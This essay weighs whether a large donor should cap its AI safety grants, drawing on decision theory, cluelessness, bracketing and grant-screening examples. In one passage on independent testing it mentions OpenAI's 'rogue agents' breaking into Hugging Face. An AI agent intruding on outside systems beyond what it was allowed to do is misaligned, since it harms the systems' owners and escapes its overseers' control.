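A donor who couldn't defend an estimate of 55% now has to defend 35% as the lowest plausible figure, which is no easier. The ceiling also depends on the stakes, falling from 37% to about 0.6% if the possible good and harm from AI are both 100 times larger. The test only rules out a negative average, so a bad result is still possible. If AI gets 37% of the $100 million and the grants do harm, the total is a loss of about 230 units.

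A donor who insists on a safe mixture also has no clear reason to give AI as much as 37%, since nets alone are safer, and the worst average is highest when AI gets nothing. Greaves and colleagues describe a common compromise, in which the donor takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases. In this example, the donor should put nothing into AI if the worst case gets more weight, and everything if the best case does. A 37% share makes sense only for a donor who gives more weight to the best case but also refuses any mixture whose average might be negative.

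St Jules treats the stricter test mostly as a personal preference. He acknowledges that it gives special status to doing nothing and resembles aversion to risk in the difference one makes oneself.

It therefore has a similar problem when several donors act. Suppose one urn contains 50 black and 50 red balls, and another contains 100 black and red balls in an unknown mix. Someone will draw one ball from each. Two donors each choose an urn, and one bets on black while the other bets on red. A winning bet saves 10 lives with the first urn and 10.5 with the second. If both choose the second urn, exactly one of them wins, so they save 10.5 lives for certain. If both choose the first because they can't assign a probability to winning with the second, they save only 10.

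### What if nobody can judge the effects at all?

The right range may be much wider than 35% to 65%. Philosophers call donors *clueless* when they can't tell whether one action is better than another, worse or exactly as good, counting all the consequences of both. Mogensen (2019) argued in *Maximal cluelessness* that many of effective altruism's rankings of causes are hard to reconcile with the maximality rule, because the indirect effects of giving are so important and so hard to predict.

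DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that nobody has thought of many of the futures that matter, so an honest estimate of an action's value must be a range, and the ranges are too wide to show which action is better. Tremlett and Aldred (2026), in *Announcing*, break his argument into steps. First, to prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, we need reason to think its expected value is higher, at least in a broad sense. Second, we shouldn't force ourselves to make a best guess when our understanding is too coarse to support one. Third, our understanding of an action's total consequences is too coarse, whether we build detailed models or rely on rules of thumb. He concludes that we have no impartial reason to prefer any action to any other.

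If that is right, it doesn't support a ceiling on AI funding, because it gives no more reason to buy bed nets than to fund AI safety. In his summary, *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni says the argument applies only to impartial altruism, so it doesn't follow that nothing we do matters.

DiGiovanni objects to precise estimates because choosing one number over its neighbours for no reason is arbitrary. One sceptic replied that every belief eventually rests on a judgement nobody can justify further, and that precise estimates work well for short-term decisions. The second point is less convincing for AI, because people who estimate its risks can't check their estimates soon afterwards, as weather forecasters can. In June 2026 Tremlett and Aldred wrote that there was no definitive critique of DiGiovanni's argument, and announced a prize of up to $50,000 for a decisive critique or an original solution.

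One proposed solution is *bracketing*, or setting aside the effects one can't judge and deciding based on the rest. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) adapts an example of Mogensen's in which a donor can either buy malaria nets or grant a wish to a critically ill child. The nets are worth 10 units to a child whose life they save, and the wish is worth 1 to the ill child. Future generations lose 100 units if resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. The chance of running out is 30% if the donor grants the wish, but could be anywhere from 30% to 80% if the donor buys nets, because the nets might increase the population.

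The wish then has an average value of 6 units, while the nets are worth anything from −60 to 15, so the donor can't say that saving a child's life is better than granting a wish. With bracketing, the donor sets future generations aside, because it isn't clear which choice is better for them, and compares 10 units with 1.

A donor can choose the worse grant by setting aside the wrong people. Suppose one grant gives 1 unit of benefit to Ana and 10 units to either Ben or Chloe, while another gives 20 units to whichever of Ben and Chloe the first grant leaves out. The second grant always does more good, 20 units against 11. But if nobody can say whether Ben or Chloe is more likely to benefit from the first grant, a donor who considers people one at a time will set them both aside and choose the first grant for Ana's sake.

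Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer to look for the largest groups for whom the comparison is clear, which here means all three people together. If the comparisons for those groups favor the same option, the donor chooses it. Impartial Partially (2026), in *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, responds to cluelessness with the version that considers people one at a time. The choice of version matters for AI because safety work might save many lives even though no one can say whose.

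In the running example, the group version doesn't produce a moderate ceiling in either of two cases, both of which assume that AI grants affect everyone about equally. If the grants' chance of helping is between 35% and 65%, it isn't clear that they benefit any group. Nets clearly benefit the children who sleep under them, so the donor should give everything to nets. If the range is 45% to 65%, AI grants have a positive average for everyone. They are then clearly better for people who would never receive a net, but nets are still better for the children who would. Because the better option differs between groups, bracketing gives no answer.

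Kollin and colleagues think bracketing favours causes with near-term benefits. A reader of Clifton's shorter account, also called *Bracketing cluelessness*, objected that AI might soon kill the people who receive bed nets, so a donor can't dismiss AI risk by setting aside the far future. DiGiovanni replied that the donor would also need to find a grant that reduces AI risk on average, and he doubts we can identify one. Even with such a grant, he expected the best animal welfare work would probably do more good for the individuals still counted in the comparison.

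Other philosophers think AI work has a narrower range of plausible effects. Greaves and MacAskill wrote in 2021 that no reasonable set of beliefs would include an estimate as low as one life saved per $100,000 spent on reducing AI risk. Kollin and colleagues call this unjustified confidence, because attempts to prevent catastrophes can backfire in ways that are hard to foresee.

Bracketing has its own problems. A donor who uses it might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Kollin and colleagues show that a suitable rule can still pick an option, and that such a donor need not make a series of trades that leaves them worse off. Clifton worries more about whether to sort people or regions of space and time into groups. Sorting regions seems to give clearer guidance, but regions don't matter morally. He also says that he and his colleagues have no satisfactory account of how to make decisions over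 time, when research could show that an effect the donor had set aside matters. This is a serious gap for a foundation that uses what it learns from one year's grants to make the next year's.

### Harm through other people's choices

Many people believe that causing harm is worse than failing to do an equal amount of good. For example, most of us think it would be wrong for a surgeon to kill one patient and use the organs to save two others.

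This duty applies to each harm separately, unlike difference-making risk aversion, so doing good elsewhere doesn't cancel a harm. Someone who pushes a stranger in front of a train can't make up for it by buying malaria nets. St Jules notes that under some theories nothing can compensate for breaking a moral rule, and that a mixture of grants usually breaks the rule if any grant in it does.

If the donor in the example counts each unit of harm from an AI grant as 1.25 units or more, every dollar is better spent on nets. Above about 1.53, the AI grants are worse than no grant. So this duty supports giving AI nothing, because if the harm AI grants might cause makes them wrong, spending 30% of the budget on them is also wrong.

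But donors don't build AI. If the OpenAI grant did harm, that was partly because OpenAI's staff chose how to spend it, rival companies chose to race and investors chose to fund them. Many people who believe in a strong duty not to harm think a person is less responsible for harm that comes about through someone else's free choice. For example, a driving instructor is less to blame for a former pupil's reckless driving than the pupil is.

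A funder can share responsibility for harm that someone else chooses to do, just as a person who lends a car to a drunk friend shares the blame for a foreseeable crash. General support for a lab that is trying to build more powerful AI is fairly close to lending the car, because the lab intends to use the money for that purpose. Funding a training course whose graduates may later join such a lab is closer to giving driving lessons to someone who may later drive drunk. Funding published safety research that a company uses to improve its products falls somewhere between the two. A ceiling on total funding would treat all three alike.

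The duty is also strongest when some people suffer so that others can benefit, as with the surgeon. With most AI safety grants, the same people face the possible harm and the possible benefit. In the earlier example, the grant lowered everyone's chance of being caught in a catastrophe from 10% to 9.9981%. Similarly, we don't usually think it wrong to offer a vaccine that has a rare but deadly side effect if it makes each patient safer overall. But patients can refuse a vaccine, and nobody asked the public about the grants. This lack of consent matters most for money that helps a company build the technology, since Carlsmith and others object that no private company should impose such a risk on everyone.

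The duty not to cause harm also cannot forbid every chance of harm. A charity that distributes bed nets uses lorries, some of which will hit people, and some of the children it saves will grow up to commit crimes. Any workable version of the duty must include a threshold for how likely and how foreseeable a harm has to be to rule out a grant, so the donor still needs at least a rough estimate of the odds.

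### Limiting how much one argument can decide

A donor might accept expected value in principle but distrust their own estimates. In a 2014 essay, Karnofsky contrasted *sequence thinking*, which follows a single chain of reasoning to its conclusion, with *cluster thinking*, which looks at a decision from several angles and limits the weight of any uncertain one. In sequence thinking, if an AI catastrophe would be a million times worse than the other problems on a donor's list, even a weak argument that a grant reduces the risk can outweigh all the evidence for bed nets. Cluster thinking gives that argument a fixed weight, however large its numbers are.

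Karnofsky was writing about how to reach decisions, but his idea can easily be adapted to dividing a budget. Suppose a donor consults five sources of guidance: a calculation of the stakes, evidence from trials, the views of AI researchers, the advice of people outside effective altruism, and ordinary moral convictions. The donor allocates 20% of the money according to each. If the calculation and the AI researchers' views favour AI safety while the other three favour nets, AI safety gets 40%. It still gets 40% if the donor later decides that the stakes are 1,000 times larger than they had thought.

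Of the views considered here, this one most naturally supports a moderate ceiling. It also explains why the donor should keep to the ceiling even when the next AI grant looks like the best option. A donor who picks the highest of many uncertain estimates will often pick an overestimate, and may not notice.

A donor can correct some of this error without a ceiling. Suppose the donor's estimates are so unreliable that each should move halfway towards the average for causes of its type. The AI estimate of 1.9 units becomes 1.2 if that average is 0.5, so AI is still better than nets. It becomes 0.95 if the average is zero, which makes nets slightly better. In both cases the donor should give everything to one cause. A ceiling is more useful against mistakes the donor can't measure, such as a bias among grantmakers who have friends at AI companies or own shares in them.

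However, the choice of five sources is arbitrary. A supporter of AI safety could gain two more votes by splitting the views of AI researchers into those of company scientists, academics and government advisers. The verdicts can also change. If dangerous behaviour by AI systems persuades people outside the movement that the problem is urgent, AI's share in the example should rise to 60%. Cluster thinking therefore supports a limit that changes with the evidence rather than a fixed one.

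A donor who distrusts long arguments, and so gives only limited weight to calculations of the stakes, should also distrust the argument that safety grants backfire. A training grant does serious harm by speeding up AI only if its graduates join companies that couldn't have hired anyone as good, their work brings forward the most advanced systems, and the lost time makes a catastrophe more likely. Distrust of long arguments is therefore a reason to spread money across causes, because any estimate could be wrong, but it isn't a special reason to fear AI grants.

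### Are malaria nets and animal charities any safer?

The case for a ceiling also assumes, in its fourth step, that other causes are more certain to do good. Their immediate effects are more certain, but a child who survives malaria may have descendants for centuries, and nobody knows whether a larger population will bring more prosperity or more conflict. Greaves and colleagues note that health charities' effects on the distant future are at least as hard to judge as those of work to prevent extinction, and plausibly harder.

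Uncertainty about the effects of nets can lower the ceiling on AI funding. In the example with a range of 35% to 65%, suppose the unknown long-run effects of nets could add or subtract up to half a unit per $1 million. In the worst case, nets then do less good to offset the possible harm from AI, so the largest AI share that passes St Jules's test falls from 37% to about 23%. If the effects could add or subtract more than one unit, nets also fail the test, and no mixture of nets and AI grants passes. If they could subtract five units, nets have a worst average of −4, which is lower than AI's −1.7, so a donor who judges by the worst case should prefer AI.

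Animal charities have the same problem, sometimes within a few years. Farming takes over land where wild animals would otherwise live. If many wild animals suffer more than they flourish, a campaign that persuades people to eat less meat could increase suffering by letting more wild animals be born. One reader of Clifton's account estimated that if the cost of electrically stunning farmed shrimp before slaughter led people to replace 0.04% of the affected shrimp with farmed fish, the effects on ants, mites and other soil animals would outweigh the benefit to the shrimp. That estimate rests on guesses about what a mite can feel, but a donor who counts every possible effect can't ignore it.

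Other attempts to reduce catastrophic risk can backfire too. Kollin and colleagues say that nuclear disarmament might weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely, and that research on new pathogens might help someone make a biological weapon. A donor who capped AI safety funding only because efforts to steer the future can go wrong would have to cap funding for these as well.

The best reply is that the evidence of a route to harm is more specific for AI grants. RLHF came from safety research and helped OpenAI to build ChatGPT, while the worry about bed nets is mostly that saving a life has effects nobody can trace. Karnofsky was discussing political opposition when he said in *Quotes* that parts of global health and farm animal welfare don't have AI's "directional ambiguity", but the point applies more widely. A safety donor might fear that a grant will speed up AI research, whereas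 a health charity has no similar reason to fear progress against malaria.

A donor can sometimes offset a specific, known side effect of another cause. One reader of St Jules's essay worried that people whose lives a charity saves will eat meat. The reader assumed that each person would live for 60 more years and that their diet would keep ten farmed animals alive at any time, for a total of 600 animal-years. Each dollar spent on cage-free campaigns was moving about ten hens into better conditions for a year. If that improvement is a tenth as good as sparing a hen from farming altogether, the donor could offset the harm from each life saved for $600, about a fifth of what it then cost to save a life. St Jules liked the method but worried that cage-free farms might be worse for hens in the short run, because more of them die there.

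This reply doesn't help a donor who wants to count every consequence for all time. In the exchange below the competition announcement, DiGiovanni gives such a donor a good reason to doubt that the unknown effects of nets cancel out, leaving only the lives saved. If the good and bad effects we haven't thought of were perfectly balanced, discovering one more of either kind would upset the balance, and we keep discovering them.

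The reply works better for a donor who gives more weight to foreseeable effects. Alexander Berger takes a view of this kind. In remarks quoted in *Bracketing cluelessness*, he accepts that most of what matters may lie in the far future, but doubts how far we can reason about or influence it. Clifton objects that we know just as little about the long-run effects of nets, so a donor needs a reason to leave those effects out, which bracketing is meant to provide.

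A donor who accepts such a reason can doubt AI grants more than nets without contradicting themselves, but they can't dismiss AI safety as speculation about the far future. Coefficient Giving thinks powerful AI could arrive within a few years, and if it caused a catastrophe, many of the victims would be people alive today, including children whom nets now protect. So a donor who focuses on foreseeable effects has to ask how likely a particular AI grant is to prevent that catastrophe and how likely the grant is to hasten it.

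## Would choosing grants differently work better than a ceiling?

A donor who fears doing harm can refuse the grants most likely to backfire without capping the total. A ceiling applies to all AI safety grants alike, although giving money to a frontier lab carries very different risks from paying someone to test that lab's models.

| Kind of grant | Likeliest routes to harm | What raises the risk |
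|---|---|---|
| Money for frontier labs | More computers and researchers for building capable AI | The lab can spend the money as it likes |
| Technical research | Better products and earlier releases | Companies want the result for commercial reasons |
| Independent testing | False reassurance, or tests that become targets | The company decides what testers see |
| Policy work | Bad laws, a backlash, power in too few hands | Experts disagree about which danger is greater |
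| Training of researchers | Graduates who end up making AI more capable | There are few safety jobs outside the labs |

Independent testing probably has the least potential to speed AI up. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Redwood's chief scientist and two researchers from METR spent six days at OpenAI investigating, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Outsiders learn what went wrong from an investigation like that, and the company gets little it can sell. The investigation could still do harm if the investigators missed something and regulators relaxed too soon. Berger told Smith that this kind of expertise clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy. If so, donors deserve much of the credit for it and would share the blame for any false reassurance.

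Technical research varies more. One useful test is whether a company would pay for the result even if it didn't fear catastrophe. The answer was yes for RLHF, which is why it spread so fast. The answer is less clear for Resolution, Irving's new organisation. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes theoretical alignment work backed by experiments with "no large training runs", and both features make the work less useful for building products. But Resolution also wants AI systems to do much of the research, and whatever it learns about automating research could help the labs automate theirs.

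The risk of a training grant depends on what else donors fund, so a ceiling can make the grant riskier even if it doesn't cut the grant itself. Berger notes that some people Coefficient tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at an AI company, and think they would do about as much good there. Suppose a programme trains 100 people and independent groups have jobs for 60 of them. If a ceiling halves the groups' funding and they can hire only 30, then 70 graduates instead of 40 have to look for work elsewhere, including at AI companies, which are hiring.

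Policy work is the hardest to screen, because the same law can look very good or very bad depending on how likely an AI takeover is. A donor who refused all policy grants would avoid funding support for bad laws, but would also give up most of the work that might slow AI down.

Grants to frontier labs are the easiest to refuse, and funders would now lose almost nothing by refusing them. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant in 2017 was nearly a quarter of what donors gave OpenAI in its early years. Anthropic's share offering raised more than 2,600 times that amount, so a $30 million grant today would not noticeably speed up a lab or give the funder influence over it. A ban on such grants would prevent a repeat of the 2017 grant, but the next serious mistake will probably be of a different kind.

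### How a ceiling can cut the wrong grants

Suppose a donor plans $100 million in AI grants, and malaria nets do 1 unit of good per $1 million. The donor's estimates are right except for the lab grant, which the donor ranks first but which does net harm.

| Kind of grant | Planned | Donor's estimate per $1 million | Actual result per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | $20 million | 8 | −2 |
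| Technical research | $30 million | 4 | 4 |
| Independent testing | $20 million | 3 | 3 |
| Policy work | $10 million | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Training | $20 million | 2 | 2 |

With no ceiling, the grants do 205 units of good. Under a $50 million ceiling, the donor keeps the two kinds of grant with the highest estimates, the lab grant and technical research, and drops testing, policy and training. Even with the other $50 million spent on nets, the total falls to 130. If the donor instead has no ceiling, refuses only the lab grant and spends that $20 million on nets, the total rises to 265.

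The ceiling does badly here because the donor would cut the grants it values least, while the harm comes from the grant it values most. The same may well have been true in 2017. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than its recent grants to four AI safety groups combined, so with a tighter AI budget it might have cut those groups' funding first.

### Can a donor who misjudged OpenAI screen grants well?

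Screening grants relies on the same kind of judgement that approved the OpenAI grant. Open Philanthropy explained that grant in detail but never discussed whether the money would speed up AI. A rule requiring every grant write-up to cover that question would have fixed the omission, but the advisers best placed to answer it worked at OpenAI.

A flat rule against a whole category requires less judgement when each grant is decided, but someone has to define the category correctly in advance. A rule against funding AI companies would have allowed the 2017 grant, because OpenAI was then a non-profit. A rule against general support for anyone trying to advance the state of the art would have blocked it.

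Resolution shows how hard the line is to draw. Like OpenAI in 2017, it is a young non-profit with famous researchers and a mission to make AI go well. Its $160 million is more than OpenAI's donors gave in total from 2016 to 2019. Resolution reports that the grant was confirmed only six weeks after the first conversation. An important difference is that Resolution works on alignment, whereas most of OpenAI's work was on making AI more capable.

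Resolution gets $108 million of the grant as a base, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power it needs. These conditions guard against waste more than harm, since a group whose results were speeding AI up could easily meet both. A donor worried about acceleration could also make the later money depend on an outside review of who was using the research and for what.

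Careful screening takes staff time, which Coefficient is short of. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* warns that when Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year. But most of the money goes out in a few large grants. The Resolution grant alone was bigger than the $157 million that Berger reports for all of Coefficient's technical AI safety grants in 2025. So a second review of the ten largest grants each year would cover a lot of money for little extra work. Berger already favours shorter investigations for lower-risk grants, which frees time for riskier ones.

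None of this helps if the donor's judgement is wrong about nearly everything. Suppose every estimate in the example except the lab's is also 3 units too high. Technical research would then do 1 unit of good per $1 million, testing would do none, and policy and training would do slight harm.

| Rule | Total if only the lab estimate is wrong | Total if the others are also 3 too high |
|---|---|---|
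| No limit | 205 | −35 |
| $50 million ceiling | 130 | 40 |
| No lab grants | 265 | 25 |
| Ceiling and no lab grants | 230 | 80 |
| Nets only | 100 | 100 |

When the errors are general, the ceiling works better than the ban, but funding nets alone works better than either. Combining the ceiling and the ban helps protect against the donor's own optimism. The ban alone is better than the combination if the donor is more than about 61% sure that only the lab estimate is wrong.

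A donor who takes general optimism seriously could also lower the estimates. If the two cases are equally likely, technical research averages 2.5 units per $1 million, testing 1.5, policy 1 and training 0.5. The donor would then fund research and testing, drop training, and have no preference between policy and nets. That budget is nearly the same as the one produced by the ceiling and the ban together, so a ceiling is useful mainly to donors who doubt that they would correct their estimates honestly.

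### Investing without keeping the shares

Coefficient Giving still puts money into companies, including for-profit ones that work on AI safety. In October 2026 it adopted a standard practice of giving any shares it gets from investing in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for bed nets (Against Malaria Foundation, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, 2026).

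Coefficient invests because some of the most important work on safety and biosecurity happens in companies, and an investment can return some of its value to charity. Under the new policy, it gives the shares away immediately, so by default neither it nor Good Ventures will keep a financial interest in the companies it funds. This is meant to keep its AI policy work credibly independent. If it held shares in a company that sells software for monitoring AI agents and also funded a campaign for a law requiring such monitoring, opponents would accuse it of lobbying for its own profit.

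Coefficient still has a faint interest in the shares doing well, because it funds the same charity and may not need to give it so much if they do. Coefficient's largest grant ever went to that charity in August 2026, with $212 million from Coefficient and $64 million from GiveWell, according to Coefficient Giving (2026). The policy also doesn't cover investments that Moskovitz and Tuna make on their own account, such as their early stake in Anthropic. Even so, it removes most of the motive critics would suspect.

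Giving the shares to charity does nothing about acceleration, because the company spends the investment the same way whoever owns the shares. Suppose Coefficient invests $20 million for a tenth of the monitoring company, which is later worth $1 billion. The foundation then gets shares worth $100 million, enough to buy bed nets that save about a million years of healthy life, at $100 per year saved. If the software also let AI companies release their models two days sooner, and losing a year of preparation adds one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe, the expected loss is about 17.5 million years of life. The nets would make up for about 6% of that. The software might prevent more harm than the two days cause, but giving the shares to charity doesn't affect whether it does.

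### What Coefficient funds, and why

Coefficient expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, about half of the $2 billion it is on track to give, though it has not published an official share. It also promised $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for the year, but by 30 November it had funded only about $373 million in grants from that sum.

That day it promised much more. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced $1.5 billion for GiveWell's main grantmaking in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria across 2027 and 2028. With the money for 2026, this comes to $4.5 billion over three years. Otis Reid, who leads Coefficient's work on global health, gives two reasons for speeding up:

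- Coefficient expects much more money for global health soon, from Good Ventures and others. Its models suggest that donors do most good by spreading spending over time, so that each year's best projects get funded. It therefore wants to spend more now, while saving a life is still relatively cheap.
- Charities need time to hire, plan and expand before they can use far larger sums.

Moskovitz and Tuna have also long wanted to give faster. When Coefficient set the 2026 figure in July, it called the increase a one-off surge.

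Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) gives further reasons for choosing GiveWell. Coefficient had just halved the standard for its own global health grants. They now have to save a year of healthy life for $100, or each dollar has to do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. GiveWell's standard was still higher, so it was turning down projects that Coefficient would have accepted. More money for GiveWell would narrow that gap. Funding GiveWell was also an easy way to scale up, because GiveWell chooses the grants.

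AI is among the reasons because it might make health charity less necessary. If AI arrives safely and makes the world far richer, poor countries will need less aid later, so a fixed sum should be given sooner. Coefficient does not mention hedging against harm from its AI grants. Berger comes closest in seeing GiveWell's safer, better-evidenced grants as a "modestly valuable" extra form of worldview diversification. But he is comparing them with Coefficient's riskier policy and research grants, and Reid thinks the comparison of standards already covers the point.

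Coefficient Giving has announced no ceiling on its AI funding, either as an amount or as a share of its giving. Berger says it tries to move money until an extra dollar does about the same good in every fund, though it still has to make some hard choices between worldviews. Within AI, it diversifies its grants and looks for work that seems good across many possible futures, which is a mild form of screening. It is also still expanding, and through *Project Tailwind* it invites people to found ambitious new safety projects on problems that nobody has taken responsibility for.

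A percentage ceiling on AI grants depends on how much other causes receive, as the GiveWell money shows. Suppose AI grants stay at $1 billion in 2027, GiveWell gets $2.5 billion, including half of the malaria money, and other causes get $500 million. AI's share falls to 25%. A 30% ceiling that would have cut $400 million in AI grants from a $2 billion budget in 2026 would now cut nothing, although the AI grants would be no safer. If the malaria money then ran out, the ceiling would require cuts again.

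### Safety budgets and AI share prices

Much of the money Coefficient expects depends on what it calls "extremely volatile assets". It doesn't name them, but Anthropic's shares fit the description. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that the company reached a value of $1.5 trillion when it went public and the founders' pledges were worth $112 billion at the offering price. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, puts the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI at about $130 billion.

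Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits shares worth 5% of the company to a new fund, subject to shareholders' approval. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, that is $75 billion. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. If the baseline were $1.5 trillion, a rise to $2.25 trillion could more than double the fund, to about $158 billion.

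Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees would together have about $370 billion for charity. If they gave away a tenth of that each year, they would give $37 billion a year, and 3% of that yearly amount would match everything Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

The money may be slow to arrive, and much of it may go elsewhere. Pollard notes that many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told him that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Anthropic says it will keep its safety research inside the company, and its main example of a use for the fund is helping workers whom AI displaces. In *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), Coefficient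 Giving says it thinks future funding for global health is as likely to be far larger than it expects as to be low or zero, and forecasts for AI safety funding are presumably at least as uncertain.

TNW argues that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative" of AI companies' valuations, so its budget would shrink just as the case for it grew stronger. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading labs are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted cited Claude's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. After such a fall, the founders' $112 billion would be worth about $22 billion. Chen suspects that Moskovitz's and Tallinn's wealth also depends heavily on AI.

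TNW's argument is too pessimistic if the shares fall because AI progress has stalled, since the money would then be needed less urgently. The argument is right if they fall because a serious accident has frightened investors.

The dependence also gives charities a reason to want AI companies to prosper. A law that slowed AI and lowered Anthropic's share price by 10% would cut the value of the founders' pledges by $11.2 billion. That could affect which laws charities campaign for, even if nobody is corrupt. Coefficient saw a similar danger in its own small investments and gave up the shares. Donors with far larger stakes could reduce the danger by selling their shares early and holding other assets, or by handing the money to people who owe the companies nothing.

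A ceiling at Coefficient would increase this dependence. Moskovitz and Tuna made their original fortune from Facebook, so Coefficient is one of the few very large safety funders whose money did not originally come from AI labs. If it gave less, a larger share of the field's budget would come from people whose wealth depends on the companies the field is supposed to check.

### What one funder's ceiling achieves when others can give

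Suppose a ceiling makes Coefficient cut $400 million of AI grants and spend the money on nets, and other donors fund $300 million of those grants. AI safety loses only $100 million. How much global health gains depends on what the other donors would otherwise have done with their $300 million. If they would have given it to global health, global health gains only $100 million overall, and Coefficient and the other donors have mostly swapped grants. If they would have left it invested, global health gains the full $400 million.

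In this example, the donor makes $400 million less in AI grants, but total AI grants fall by only $100 million because other funders make up the rest. A donor who thinks AI grants do harm and wants fewer of them in the world therefore gets a quarter of the intended cut. A donor who mainly wants to avoid causing harm personally gets the full benefit, because they no longer fund any of that $400 million. The more easily others can fill the gap, the more a ceiling limits the donor's own involvement rather than the total amount of AI grants.

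AI safety research has funders besides Coefficient. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund alongside Coefficient as supporters of one research group. AI companies also give a little. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* reports $7.5 million for outside research. But Resolution says that Coefficient will be its only funder at first, and few others could have made a grant that large in six weeks.

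Coefficient Giving says it sometimes finds outstanding opportunities that its main donor, Good Ventures, chooses not to pursue. If other donors had quickly funded them all, the best would be gone. Yet Coefficient still rates the AI grants it can offer new donors well above Good Ventures' marginal ones. It has an interest in telling donors this, but if it is right, grants that Good Ventures declined have often stayed unfunded. That could change once Anthropic's employees can sell their shares and donate the proceeds.

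Other donors probably wouldn't replace the lost funding evenly across the field. People who own shares in AI companies will find it easier to support research that makes models more reliable than campaigns to slow the companies down, and Anthropic has ruled out using its fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. A ceiling at Coefficient could therefore shift the field from the work most likely to slow AI down to the research most likely to speed it up.

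Refusing particular grants has the same limitation, since another donor may fund what Coefficient turns down. A frontier lab that it refused would hardly be affected. But Coefficient also directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, so publishing and explaining a rule could influence what other people fund. If it turned grants down only because it had reached a ceiling, it wouldn't warn those donors which ones were dangerous. Some of the rejected proposals would then go to newly rich donors with no staff to check them.
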